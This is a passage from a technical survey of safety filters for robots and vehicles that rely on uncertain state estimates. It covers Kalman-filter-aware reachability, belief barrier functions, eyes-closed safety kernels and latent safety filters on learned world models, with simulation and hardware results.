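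Other methods correct for the shift by giving more weight to calibration cases that the new controller is likely to encounter. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate in practice, especially for high-dimensional data such as images.

Engineers can also finish the controller and then test that exact version on new runs. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters and Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this approach for controllers that switch to a safety filter when necessary. The score is the smallest safety margin in each run, so the result applies directly to safety rather than to estimation error. After 300 independent runs without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the controller is safe in at least 99 percent of runs. If they change the controller, they have to repeat the test on new runs.

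### Unfamiliar scans and images

None of these repairs covers a sensor reading unlike anything in the calibration data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) widens the safety margin when a scan or image looks unfamiliar. The method needs only a number U that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, not the true state or any knowledge of what has changed.

They tried two ways of calculating U. A *deep ensemble* consists of five networks trained from different random starting points, and U measures how much their estimates disagree. The other method, SCOD, needs only one network. It checks whether small changes in the network's weights would affect its output for the new input in the same way as for the training data.

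On familiar data, Yun and Azizan divide each estimation error by U and take the largest ratio, φ. The margin for a new input is φ·U, which the filter uses as the error bound in the measurement-robust barrier condition. For the model car with SCOD, the margin averages about 0.18 on familiar scans. On the unfamiliar scans in the test, U is typically 2.5 times as high, which raises the margin to about 0.44.

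A familiar input with a very low U and an ordinary error can make φ far too large, so Yun and Azizan remove inputs whose U is more than one standard deviation from the average. When they kept nearly all of them, the car reached its goal in 28 percent of runs, down from 96 percent.

The network had learned to locate small round obstacles from laser scans. In the test, the car had to drive around much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each row of the table is based on 1,000 simulated runs.

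| Filter and obstacles | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier, familiar obstacles | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary barrier, unfamiliar obstacles | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD, unfamiliar obstacles | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with ensemble, unfamiliar obstacles | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was better at distinguishing unfamiliar scans from familiar ones, but its U rose so sharply that the car usually stopped before reaching the goal. A better detector of unfamiliar inputs therefore doesn't necessarily make a better safety margin, because the size of the margin also has to match the size of the error.

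The SCOD margin did not match the actual error well either. The true distance to the obstacle was within the margin only 21 percent of the time, and the true angle 54 percent of the time, so a valid error bound can't explain the absence of collisions. The extra caution seems to have been enough to steer the car around these obstacles, but might not be for others. The filter was also given the true size of each obstacle, which a real car would have to estimate.

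In a second simulation, a four-legged robot used a camera to avoid an obstacle while its controller deliberately steered towards it. The network had been trained on clear images of a sphere, but in the unfamiliar runs the obstacle was a cube in what looked like dense fog. With the ordinary filter, the robot collided in 2 percent of the familiar runs and 97 percent of the unfamiliar ones. With either version of ATOM-CBF, it had no collisions in 100 unfamiliar runs. The wider margin can therefore prevent collisions when the estimates are very poor, but the robot had no goal to reach, so the test did not measure how much the extra caution would interfere with a task.

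Yun and Azizan do not claim a formal guarantee for unfamiliar inputs. Such a guarantee would require the error to stay below φ·U on those inputs, and familiar data cannot establish this. When no action satisfies the filter's condition, they also let the filter violate it at a penalty. The greatest danger is a wrong estimate with a low U. Five networks trained on the same images can all make the same mistake, such as mistaking a marking at the side of a runway for the centreline. Their estimates would then agree, so U would be low and the margin would stay narrow.

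## Avoiding a pursuer when the estimate's uncertainty keeps changing

ATOM-CBF sets its margin according to the latest scan, but planning a manoeuvre also requires predicting how accurate the estimate will be during the manoeuvre. A Kalman filter, one of the most common observers, has an equation for this prediction. Paudel and Borquez built that equation into a reachability calculation and used the result to steer simulated vehicles away from a pursuer and around obstacles.

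As in the braking example, an ordinary filter that relies on an estimate may not act until the true state is already unsafe. A margin that covers the estimation error when the filter acts can become too small if the error grows before the manoeuvre ends.

### Estimate, covariance and innovation

A Kalman filter computes a state estimate and a *covariance*, which describes how large the estimation error is likely to be. For a single variable, the covariance is the variance Σ, the square of the error's standard deviation. For several variables, it is a matrix that also describes how the variables' errors are related.

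Suppose a vehicle moves along a line at a known speed v, plus random disturbances of strength q. A sensor measures its position with random noise of strength r. The *innovation* e is the part of a measurement that the filter did not expect, e = y − p̂, where y is the measured position and p̂ the estimate. The filter follows the equations

dp̂/dt = v + (Σ/r)·e and dΣ/dt = q − Σ²/r.

An innovation moves the estimate more when the estimate is uncertain or the sensor is accurate. Disturbances raise the variance and measurements lower it, until the two effects balance at Σ = √(qr).

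In the pursuer test, q and r are both 0.05, so the variance settles at 0.05, a standard deviation of about 0.22 m. If the variance starts at 0.001, three standard deviations grow from 0.09 m to 0.46 m after half a second and 0.59 m after one second. A margin that fits the error at the start is therefore much too small a second later. The equation for the variance does not contain the measurements, so a computer can calculate this growth in advance, although it cannot predict the innovations.

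### A game over estimates

The reachability calculation for the taxiing aircraft needed a fixed controller, because a controller can't compute its action from an unknown state. Paudel and Borquez instead compute the value function over quantities available to the controller: the variables it measures exactly, the estimates of the others, and the covariance. These form the *belief state* z. In the pursuer test, z has six components: two estimated position coordinates, the relative heading, and three entries of the covariance matrix.

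The controller plays against an adversary that chooses the physical disturbances and also the innovation. Real innovations are random and have no upper limit, so the method restricts each component to

|eᵢ| ≤ κ√(Σᵢᵢ + r),

where κ is a multiplier that the designer chooses, usually 3. At the settled variance, the adversary can move the estimate by up to 0.95 m/s in each coordinate, although the vehicles themselves travel at only 0.75 m/s. At a variance of 0.001, a measurement hardly affects the estimate, and the adversary can move it by only about 1 cm/s.

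The failure set also grows with the uncertainty. If ℓ(p̂) is the distance between the estimated position and a collision, the margin becomes

ℓ(z) = ℓ(p̂) − κ√λ,

where λ is the variance in the least certain direction. With κ = 3 and the settled variance, a collision zone of radius 0.25 m grows to 0.92 m. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation then gives a value function V(z), as it did for the aircraft. If the state is known exactly at the start and no disturbances act, the covariance stays at zero and the result is the ordinary unsafe set.

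Six to nine variables are too many to solve the equation on a grid, so Paudel and Borquez use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled points. For the pursuer, they could check the network against a grid solution in the special case where both coordinates are equally uncertain and their errors are unrelated. The network classified between 3.9 and 8.5 percent of the unsafe set as safe.

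### Where the 0.989 comes from

If V(z) is positive, the present margin ℓ(z) is positive too, because V never exceeds ℓ. The estimated position is then more than κ√λ from a collision, so a collision requires an estimation error larger than κ√λ.

Assume that the error in the two position coordinates is Gaussian, with the covariance that the filter reports. Dividing the error by its standard deviation in each principal direction gives a standard Gaussian in the plane. The probability that its length lies between s and s + ds is the density, e^(−s²/2)/(2π), times the area of a thin ring, 2πs ds. The probability that it exceeds κ is therefore

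∫ s·e^(−s²/2) ds from κ to infinity = e^(−κ²/2).

For κ = 3 this is 0.011, so the vehicle is clear of a collision with probability at least 0.989. For κ = 2 that lower bound is 0.865. The familiar 99.7 percent for three standard deviations applies only to a single variable.

The bound requires only that ℓ(z) be positive, which the filter can check without the neural network. The filter uses the value function to keep ℓ(z) positive in the future.

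### The pursuer

In the first test, two vehicles move at 0.75 m/s, and the evader must stay more than 0.25 m from the pursuer. The evader can turn faster but has only an estimate of the pursuer's position. The pursuer knows the true positions and steers in the most dangerous way. Paudel and Borquez ran 7,500 five-second simulations for each filter at each of three initial variances.

| Filter | Collisions at initial variance 0.001 / 0.025 / 0.05 | Runs in which the filter engaged |
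|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 / 28.0 / 25.4% | n/a |
| Ordinary | 30.4 / 26.9 / 24.3% | 22.8 / 21.1 / 19.7% |
| Ordinary, 0.67 m margin | 10.7 / 8.5 / 7.1% | 76.8 / 55.9 / 46.7% |
| Ordinary, 0.82 m margin | 7.2 / 5.0 / 4.1% | 85.5 / 64.3 / 52.7% |
| Belief barrier function | 7.7 / 5.2 / 3.8% | 76.1 / 60.6 / 51.4% |
| Estimation-aware | 2.5 / 0.3 / 0.1% | 100 / 98.8 / 91.3% |

The ordinary filter hardly helped because it engaged only after 1.4 to 1.8 seconds on average, when the pursuer was already too close. The estimation-aware filter engaged after 0.16 to 0.63 seconds. Collisions were rarer at higher initial variances even without a filter, probably because every run started 0.3 m outside the estimation-aware unsafe set, which is larger when the estimate is less certain.

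In the runs that started at the settled variance of 0.05, the covariance did not change, and the constant margin of 0.67 m equaled three standard deviations. Both filters therefore enlarged the collision zone by the same amount, yet 7.1 percent of the runs with the constant margin ended in a collision, compared with 0.1 percent with the estimation-aware filter. The difference must come from how the filters handle innovations. New measurements can push the estimate into the enlarged zone even while the evader steers as well as it can, and only the estimation-aware filter allows for this in advance.

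That protection makes the filter very cautious. Without a filter, about 70 to 75 percent of the runs had no collisions, but the estimation-aware filter engaged in nearly all of them, so it intervened needlessly in at least 65 percent of runs. The noise was deliberately large, so a better sensor would reduce this share. Paudel and Borquez did not test a constant margin above 0.82 m, so a larger one might also have prevented most collisions.

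### The quadrotor

In the second test, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane has to fly around an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m while wind always pushes it in a harmful direction. Its speed and tilt are known, but its position has to be estimated with an H∞ filter, a relative of the Kalman filter designed for the worst noise instead of average noise. The filter's matrix is an upper bound on the covariance, which is enough for the probability bound to hold.

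Each row of the table is based on 2,000 runs. Clearance is the smallest distance to the obstacle's edge during a run, and the last column shows the total change the filter made to the controller's commands.

| Filter | κ | Collisions | Mean clearance | Total change to commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 100% | −0.44 m | 0 |
| Ordinary | n/a | 70.8% | −0.08 m | 3.47 |
| Ordinary, smaller margin | 2 | 4.20% | 0.27 m | 3.38 |
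| Ordinary, smaller margin | 3 | 0.20% | 0.43 m | 3.39 |
| Ordinary, larger margin | 2 | 0% | 0.52 m | 3.47 |
| Ordinary, larger margin | 3 | 0% | 0.79 m | 3.61 |
| Belief barrier function | 2 | 16.7% | 0.13 m | 7.77 |
| Belief barrier function | 3 | 2.50% | 0.28 m | 7.98 |
| Estimation-aware | 2 | 1.55% | 0.32 m | 3.03 |
| Estimation-aware | 3 | 0% | 0.49 m | 2.93 |

A well-chosen constant margin did nearly as well here. The larger margin at κ = 2, about 0.55 m, also prevented every collision and kept almost the same clearance as the estimation-aware filter at κ = 3, but it changed the commands about 18 percent more. The smaller margin at κ = 3 led to four collisions in 2,000 runs, too few to distinguish reliably from none.

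This is unsurprising because the uncertainty never changes in this test. The filter's matrix starts at its settled value, and its equation does not depend on where the quadrotor flies. The estimation-aware filter could therefore gain only by anticipating the innovations.

### The car that leaves its beacon behind

In the third test, the uncertainty does depend on the route. A car travels at a constant 1 m/s and measures its position relative to a beacon. The noise strength is 0.01 + 0.01·d², where d is the distance to the beacon in metres. The car starts near the beacon and heads for a goal 4 m from it, with an obstacle halfway, so the noise strength rises from about 0.01 to 0.17. The car never measures its heading and must infer it from successive positions. An error in heading adds to the position error as the car drives.

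The estimation-aware filter enlarges the obstacle by about 0.3 m near the beacon and by about 1.2 m far from it. The value function accounts for the estimate getting worse along the way. Each filter again ran 2,000 times, with κ = 3 for the filters that use it.

| Filter | Collisions | Share of time the filter was active | Total change to steering | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | n/a | 0 | 6.5% |
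| Ordinary | 61.3% | 19% | 0.98 | 38.7% |
| Ordinary, 0.67 m margin | 0.15% | 29% | 2.71 | 99.4% |
| Ordinary, 1.47 m margin | 0% | 49% | 5.25 | 96.8% |
| Belief barrier function | 1.20% | 40% | 2.19 | 98.7% |
| Estimation-aware | 0% | 29% | 3.34 | 99.9% |

The estimation-aware filter changed the steering 36 percent less than the 1.47 m margin, which covers the largest uncertainty anywhere in the area. The 0.67 m margin changed it even less and led to only three collisions. Paudel and Borquez calculated this margin from the settled uncertainty at the obstacle, so it was the right size where it mattered. Engineers can do the same if they know where the obstacle will be. The test did not include obstacles both near the beacon and far from it, in which case a single margin would be too wide for some or too narrow for others.

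### A probability for each moment and for each run

In the pursuer test, 2.5 percent of runs at the lowest initial variance had collisions. This is consistent with the bound, which limits the collision probability at a given moment to 1.1 percent, because different runs can collide at different moments. If every collision lasted half a second, a tenth of the run, only about 0.25 percent of runs would be in collision at a typical moment.

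For a round obstacle, the bound is also looser than necessary because it counts large errors in every direction, when only errors towards the obstacle can cause a collision. When the estimate is three standard deviations away from the obstacle, the probability of an error large enough to cause a collision is at most 0.13 percent.

However, the bound applies only while V is positive, and a real innovation can exceed the adversary's limit. In the pursuer test, once the variance has settled, the filter's model predicts that random innovations move one coordinate of the estimate by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.22√T metres over T seconds. Three standard deviations are 0.67√T metres, while the adversary can move the estimate by 0.95T metres. Random movement can therefore exceed the supposed worst case over periods shorter than half a second. Over longer periods the adversary is much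 more harmful, because random innovations partly cancel out.

The value functions also have a horizon of only one second, although the runs last five to eight seconds. A belief state that is safe for the next second may still make a later collision unavoidable. Because of this short horizon and the neural network's errors, the theorem does not fully apply to the simulated filter, even if the covariance is correct.

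Jahanshahi and Chen's calibrated bound holds for a whole run without assuming Gaussian errors, but a car like the one above would have to allow for the error it has far from the beacon even when it is close.

### Is the covariance correct?

The simulations were a weak test of the Gaussian assumption. In the first two, the position enters the equations linearly and the simulated noise matches the filter's noise model, so the Kalman filter's covariance is exact. The car is a somewhat harder case, because its unknown heading affects its motion nonlinearly and the noise level has to be approximated from the car's estimated position.

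With nonlinear measurements, a Kalman filter's reported covariance is usually too small. Jiang, Shi and Moura (2024), in *Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration*, prove this tendency for a general class of filters, assuming that the filters' approximations are right on average. A Kalman filter weights each measurement to minimise its predicted error. In a nonlinear system that prediction is only approximate, so the filter minimises an approximate error and then reports the result as if it were the real one.

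A more accurate sensor can make this worse, because the filter's reported error shrinks faster than its actual error. The filter then gives later measurements too little weight to correct its estimate. Jiang and colleagues propose recalculating the covariance after each update and undoing the update if it appears to have increased the error. In simulations of five applications, this often reduced estimation errors by more than a factor of ten when sensor noise was low.

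A standard check divides a filter's squared error by its reported variance, and the average should be about 1. In a battery simulation in *Probe Sets for Nonlinear Kalman Filtering* (2026), one published filter scored between 1,300 and 4,100, so its typical error was at least 36 times the reported standard deviation. *T-ESKF* (2025) reports a similar fault in a standard filter for navigation by camera and motion sensors. The filter's heading error exceeded three reported standard deviations because its approximation made the heading seem observable when it was not.

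*Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) found that, on real driving data, the position errors of a common nonlinear Kalman filter fell within the 90 percent interval only 45 percent of the time. The mean of the scaled squared error was over 40 times the median, even after the researchers removed the largest 5 percent of values. That ratio would be about 1.4 for two-dimensional Gaussian errors, so these errors were far from Gaussian as well as larger than reported.

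A vehicle on the road can't run this check because it doesn't know its true position. It can check whether its innovations are as large as expected, but this is less informative. For the same filter and data, 75 percent of the position innovations fell within their 90 percent interval, which would have made the filter look much better than it was.

The probability bound is sensitive to such faults. For κ = 3, it drops from 98.9 percent to 68 percent if the actual errors are twice as large as reported, and to 39 percent if they are three times as large. If the covariance is correct but the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality still guarantees 78 percent. Engineers can deliberately enlarge the covariance, but they then need evidence that it is large enough. The hard error bounds for the quadrotor's observer avoid the Gaussian assumption but require firm limits on the noise.

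### Constraining the distribution itself

A *belief barrier function* applies the barrier inequality to the Gaussian distribution instead of to the state. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define it for a flat boundary, such as a wall, as

h = (distance from the estimate to the wall) − c·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation towards the wall and c depends on the accepted risk. For a 1 percent risk, c is 2.33. If h is not negative, the probability that the vehicle has passed the wall is at most 1 percent.

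Between measurements, the estimate and covariance change predictably, so an ordinary barrier inequality keeps h from becoming negative. When a measurement arrives, the estimate jumps. Suppose the variance is 0.3 before the measurement, the noise variance is 0.1, and h is exactly zero. The estimate is then 1.27 from the wall. The measurement reduces the variance to 0.075, so the required distance falls to 0.64. h becomes negative if the estimate jumps more than 0.64 towards the wall. The jump has a standard deviation of 0.47, so this happens about 9 percent of the time. Vahs and colleagues add a further margin to reduce this probability. In the example, an extra 0.47 would reduce it to 1 percent.

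Paudel and Borquez's baseline is a belief barrier function that assumes the innovation is zero, so their tests do not show how well one performs with this extra margin. In the beacon test, measurements pushed the estimate across the barrier in 78 percent of runs. The baseline also found no valid steering command in 13 percent of time steps, because the car was heading straight for the obstacle's centre and a small turn in either direction then has no immediate effect on the constraint. The margin would not solve this second problem.

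Belief barrier functions have stronger practical evidence. Vahs and colleagues used one to fly a small quadrotor through a U-shaped corridor 20 times without a collision while they varied the sensor noise and the measurement rate. An ordinary barrier filter failed to keep the quadrotor safe. In another flight, the quadrotor measured only its speed, so its position became steadily less certain. The belief barrier filter moved it closer to the middle of a permitted box as the uncertainty grew, and it stayed inside even though a fan blew on it and a pilot tried to steer it out.

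The filter is also easier to compute. A belief barrier function needs only a small optimisation over the motor commands at each step, and the filter can run up to 1,000 times a second. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the belief state has 90 numbers, and a value function would have to cover all 90 dimensions, ten times as many as in the largest test of the estimation-aware method. However, a value function accounts for the future, while a barrier filter uses only the present belief and can leave the vehicle stuck, as happened to the quadrotor for 5 to 10 seconds in front of an obstacle in the corridor.

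*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* represents beliefs that are not Gaussian by thousands of possible states, called particles. Particles can describe a vehicle that is in one of two separate places, where a single Gaussian would be misleading. A second controller steers the robot to where it can learn more about its position. For example, a floating robot on a test platform found its position by bumping into walls and sensing the impacts. The guarantee assumes that the particles are independent samples from the correct distribution, which is only approximately true for any finite number of particles.

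### Losing sight of the other vehicle

All these filters assume that measurements keep arriving. If the sensor in the pursuer test failed, the variance would grow by 0.05 every second without limit, but the value function assumes that measurements keep the variance at or below that level. The pursuer could also change its heading, which the filter treats as known.

Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, plan for such a failure. They assume that a car always knows its own state but may lose sight of another vehicle at any moment. They first find every state the other vehicle could reach after the last observation, a consistent set that grows with time. They then work backwards to find the states from which the car could avoid that whole growing set with a manoeuvre it fixes in advance. These states form the *eyes-closed safety kernel*.

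While the car can see the other vehicle, it can take any action that keeps it inside the kernel. If it loses sight of the other vehicle, it follows the stored manoeuvre until observations return. The kernel is smaller than the ordinary safe set because the car can't count on seeing which way the other vehicle turns before passing on the other side. The guarantee requires limits on how the other vehicle can move, but no probability distribution.

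Laine and colleagues calculated the kernel for two cars over five seconds. The evading car could travel at up to 4 units per second and the pursuer at up to 3, so the evading car could escape from most starting positions by driving away. It could not escape if the cars were already touching, or if it was heading towards the pursuer and could not turn away in time. They did not test the kernel on a real vehicle. The same method can account for a vehicle that the car has not seen yet by assuming that one could be anywhere beyond the range of its sensors.

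The car has to detect immediately that it has lost sight of the other vehicle. This is easy if the camera stops sending images, but not if the tracker gives a wrong position with a small covariance. In that case, the car would never start the manoeuvre.

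## A cooking robot whose learned state leaves out temperature

In the systems described so far, engineers decided in advance which quantities make up the state. For some tasks, nobody can write such a list. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a robot that must not spill the contents of a soft bag or topple a stack of objects. Researchers therefore let neural networks learn a state from camera images, but the learned state may leave out the quantity that determines safety. Kim and colleagues tested such a case with a robot arm that had to keep a pan of wax from overheating. They published this test in October 2025 and added one with a bottle of rice in a later revision.

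### A state learned from images

A *world model* is a group of neural networks that learns from recorded images and actions how a scene changes. The model in the wax test has four parts:

- The *encoder* combines the current image with the previous prediction and returns the latent z, here a list of 544 numbers.
- The *latent dynamics* predict the next latent from the current latent and an action.
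- The *decoder* turns a latent back into an image.
- The *failure classifier* ℓ(z) returns a positive number for safe latents and a negative one for failures.

The networks learn by reconstructing the recorded images, predicting the next latent and matching labels of each moment as safe or unsafe. The latent can carry information from earlier images because the encoder also receives the previous prediction. Engineers don't assign a physical quantity to any of the 544 numbers.

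A *latent safety filter* uses a safety value function over latents instead of physical states. It satisfies

V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where z′ is the predicted latent after action a, and γ is slightly below 1. If γ were exactly 1, this would be the same now-or-later rule as in the reachability calculation for the taxiing aircraft. But a function with the same very low value at every latent would satisfy that equation too. A γ below 1 leaves only one solution.

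A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves a policy by trial and error, learns V together with a fallback policy. All trials take place inside the world model. In the wax test, each trial starts from five recorded steps and continues for up to 16 predicted steps, or about five seconds. When the robot is working, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed action would lead to. If V is too low at that latent, the fallback policy takes over.

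The filter therefore depends on the latent twice, once to recognise danger and once to learn which actions lead away from it.

### The pan that stayed on the hot plate

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways a latent state can be inadequate. In an *estimation gap*, a danger is already present but cannot be detected from the observations, such as the heat of wax in a colour image. In a *prediction gap*, a failure is visible only once it has happened, such as rice spilling from an opaque bottle.

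The wax task tests the estimation gap. The arm holds a pan over a hot plate and can only raise or lower the pan. The proposed policy keeps the pan where it is, so the filter has to lift it. The researchers recorded 180 runs with a colour camera and a thermal camera. They labelled a moment unsafe if the average brightness of the wax in the thermal image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They built three world models and tested the filter from each in 20 trials.

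| Images the filter receives | Images the model learned to reconstruct | Share of all cases wrongly classified as unsafe | Trials in which the robot lifted the pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Colour | 13.1% | 3 of 20 |
| Colour and thermal | Colour and thermal | 0.1% | 20 of 20 |
| Colour | Colour and thermal | 7.7% | 20 of 20 |

The filter trained on colour images alone failed to lift the pan in 85 percent of its trials. It intervened at an average brightness of 0.59, well before the limit, although the timing varied widely. But the fallback policy then left the pan on the plate.

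The fallback policy did not lift the pan because it had learned from a world model that predicted lifting would end in failure. When Kim and colleagues gave the colour model a recorded sequence in which the arm lifts the pan, it predicted the movement correctly but classified the result as a failure. Over 16 predicted steps, the colour model missed about as many failures as the model with thermal input (1.9 and 2.0 percent of all cases), but it wrongly predicted a failure in 14.8 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the thermal model. These false alarms, which engineers usually regard as harmless, made the only safe action look dangerous.

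In a simulation that isolates the problem, a small vehicle starts on a hot area of the floor and must leave before it overheats. The colour camera shows the burn only after the vehicle leaves the hot area, much as a cook sees that toast has burnt only after turning it over. The filter trained on colour images learned to stay on the hot area, where no image shows a burn. With thermal images added, the filter learned to accelerate away.

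### How much an image reveals

Kim and colleagues also looked for a way to predict such failures before anyone builds a filter. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the *entropy* of the label, its uncertainty before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing the reduction, H(Y) − H(Y | X), by H(Y) gives a score from 0, if the observation provides no information about the label, to 1, if it determines the label.

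Kim and colleagues measured scores of 0.221 for colour images of the wax, 0.801 for thermal images, and 0.853 for the two together. Suppose 10 percent of moments are unsafe, which gives an entropy of 0.47 bits. At these scores, a colour image would leave 0.37 bits of uncertainty and a thermal image would leave 0.09.

To estimate the score, they froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on its output to predict the probability of danger. They measured how much probability the classifier assigned to the correct labels. A better classifier might extract more information from the same output, so the estimate is a lower bound on the score.

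The gap in ordinary accuracy is smaller, with 87 percent for colour images and 97 percent for thermal ones, but accuracy is misleading when unsafe cases are rare. In a related test on the wax data, about 10 percent of cases were unsafe, so a classifier that always predicted "safe" would have been right about 90 percent of the time.

The wax scores are rough because they come from only four test runs. They also describe the encoder's output, so a low score alone does not show whether the camera failed to record the temperature or the encoder failed to pass it on.

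### Thermal images in training only

The third filter in the table receives only colour images during operation, but its world model also had to reconstruct the thermal images during training. This technique is called *privileged supervision* because the model learns from a sensor that the robot will not have later.

The extra supervision changed the latent, which combines images and actions over time. To reconstruct thermal images from the latent, the model had to learn that wax heats up on the plate and cools when the arm lifts the pan. The fallback policy could then learn that lifting helps, and the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The mutual information of the encoder's output stayed low, at 0.15, because the supervision cannot add information to a colour image.

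The filter with privileged supervision still timed its interventions poorly. It intervened over a wide range of temperatures, often much too early, while the filter with a thermal camera usually intervened just before the limit. If two pans look alike and receive the same treatment but start at different temperatures, the half-distance limit implies that no estimate from colour images can be accurate for both. Knowing whether the temperature would rise or fall was enough to choose the right action, but timing it well required knowing the temperature itself.

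*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly states that a latent needs to preserve only the distinctions that determine how an action affects safety, not every detail of the past.

### A bottle that might be empty

The rice task tests the prediction gap. A robot arm tips an opaque bottle that may contain rice. Tipping the bottle can cause a spill only if it contains rice. The colour camera shows the rice only when it is falling. A touch sensor, which records how the bottle presses on the gripper, can help distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

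The policy proposes about one second of movement at a time. The world model predicts eight frames of the outcome, and the classifier gives each frame a probability of failure. If the highest probability is below a threshold, the robot carries out the first half of the movement and plans again; otherwise, it holds still.

Kim and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, using recorded movements that had caused spills and aiming to allow at most 12 percent of such movements. This gave a threshold of 0.24 for the filter with touch and 0.02 for the filter with colour images alone. The colour model had assigned some recorded spills a probability of only about 2 percent, so the filter had to refuse nearly everything to catch enough of them.

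| Filter | Trials with a spill | Harmless pours allowed with an empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 14% | 18% |
| Colour images and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two filters equally safe, but the colour filter blocked 82 percent of the harmless pours.

The inequality from Wan and colleagues in the first section suggests that a better classifier would hardly have helped. If full and empty bottles look identical, a filter with a 14 percent chance of allowing a spill can't allow more than 14 percent of the harmless pours without further information. The colour filter already allows about that many, at 18 percent, and the small difference could be due to chance or slight visual clues.

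### States that share a latent

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, show how engineers can quantify this drawback from recorded data. A latent filter computes its decision from the latent z and the proposed action u, so it gives the same decision for the same action in any two states that share a latent. If the action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, the filter is wrong in at least one of them, however sophisticated it is.

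Latents are continuous, so two recorded images almost never have exactly the same latent. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents and similar actions into *cells* and consider a filter that makes one decision for each cell. The *overlap* is the share of recorded safe actions whose cell also contains a recorded unsafe action.

This is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse if it accepts none of the recorded unsafe actions. Suppose cell j contains aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ unsafe ones. The filter must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, including all aⱼ safe actions in that cell. The sum of these aⱼ divided by the total number of safe actions is the overlap, so the filter cannot refuse a smaller share. It need not refuse a larger one, because it can accept all the other cells without accepting a recorded unsafe action.

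The following table uses invented numbers for the pan of wax. The proposed action is always to hold the pan still for another five seconds.

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe | Decision | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan raised | 40 | 0 | accept | 0 |
| Pan on the plate, wax looks solid | 45 | 5 | refuse | 45 |
| Pan on the plate, wax looks soft | 15 | 20 | refuse | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 25 | | 60 |

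The overlap is 60 percent. Accepting the middle cell would reduce the refusals to 15 but allow 5 of the 25 unsafe actions. A latent that recorded the temperature could split the middle cell into a cool part with 42 safe actions and no unsafe ones, and a hot part with 3 safe actions and 5 unsafe ones. The overlap would then fall to 18 percent.

The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If they are small enough, each contains a single recorded action and the overlap is zero for any latent. If they are large, one unsafe action rules out many safe ones. A trained classifier can also make different decisions within a cell, so the overlap does not limit the filters that engineers use. The overlap is best for comparing latents at the same resolution.

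### What the sensor lacks and what the encoder discards

States can share a latent for two reasons. If they produce the same observation, every encoder gives them the same latent, and only a better sensor or a longer history of observations can separate them. If they produce different observations that the encoder maps to the same latent, a better encoder can separate them.

The colour image does not show the rice in the opaque bottle, so no encoder can recover it. The wax involves both missing information and information that a model may fail to use. A sequence of colour images and actions contains evidence about how long the pan has been heating. The first colour model apparently did not use this evidence, but the model trained with privileged supervision did. The images do not show the starting temperature, which would explain why the timing did not improve as much.

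Mootz and colleagues tested a case where the information is in the image. In a simulated U-shaped maze, a planner uses a world model to push a ball towards a goal. A block stands at a random position, visible to the camera but absent from the separate measurements of the ball's position and speed. The filter checks five pushes at a time and brakes the ball if it refuses them. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. They compared three existing designs:

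- The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier learns to predict safety from its latent.
- The world model's training includes the safety labels, so that the planner and the filter share one latent.
- The world model stays as it is, and a second encoder learns from the safety labels alone. Its latent has only 20 numbers, compared with 192 in the other two designs.

They calibrated all three filters to accept an unsafe action with a probability of at most 2 percent. They also created 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, and gave each pair an action that is unsafe in one scene and safe in the other.

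| | World model's latent | Latent trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, if caused by the block | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs with both decisions correct | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

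The world model's encoder received images of the block but left its position out of the latent, so the two scenes in every pair had practically the same latent. The encoder had learned to make the next latent predictable, which it could do without recording where the block was. Adding the safety labels to its training made little difference, perhaps because the original training objective still dominated, although Mootz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

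The filter on the world model's latent accepted 1.8 percent of all unsafe actions, within its calibration target, but 15.3 percent of those caused by the block. The overall rate was low because most unsafe actions involved the walls, and the ball's position is enough to predict those. Engineers who checked only the overall rate would not have noticed that the filter failed to respond to the block.

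Without a filter, the planner also reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7 percent with the separate safety encoder. The other two filters had fewer collisions, 4 and 1 percent, mainly because they so often stopped the ball before it had moved far.

The comparison is limited to one maze and one world model, and the first two designs are each based on a single training run. In the planner test, the safety encoder used the classifier trained with it, while the other designs used a standard one. The 2 percent bound applies to the random actions in the recorded data, and a planner may propose different ones.

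The share of safe actions refused depends on how well the classifier learns to use its input, as well as on what information the input contains. When the same kind of classifier received the exact positions of the ball and the block, it refused 25.9 percent of safe actions, more than with the safety encoder. The scene pairs are the clearest evidence about the encoder because only the block differs between them.

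### When a missing quantity is harmless

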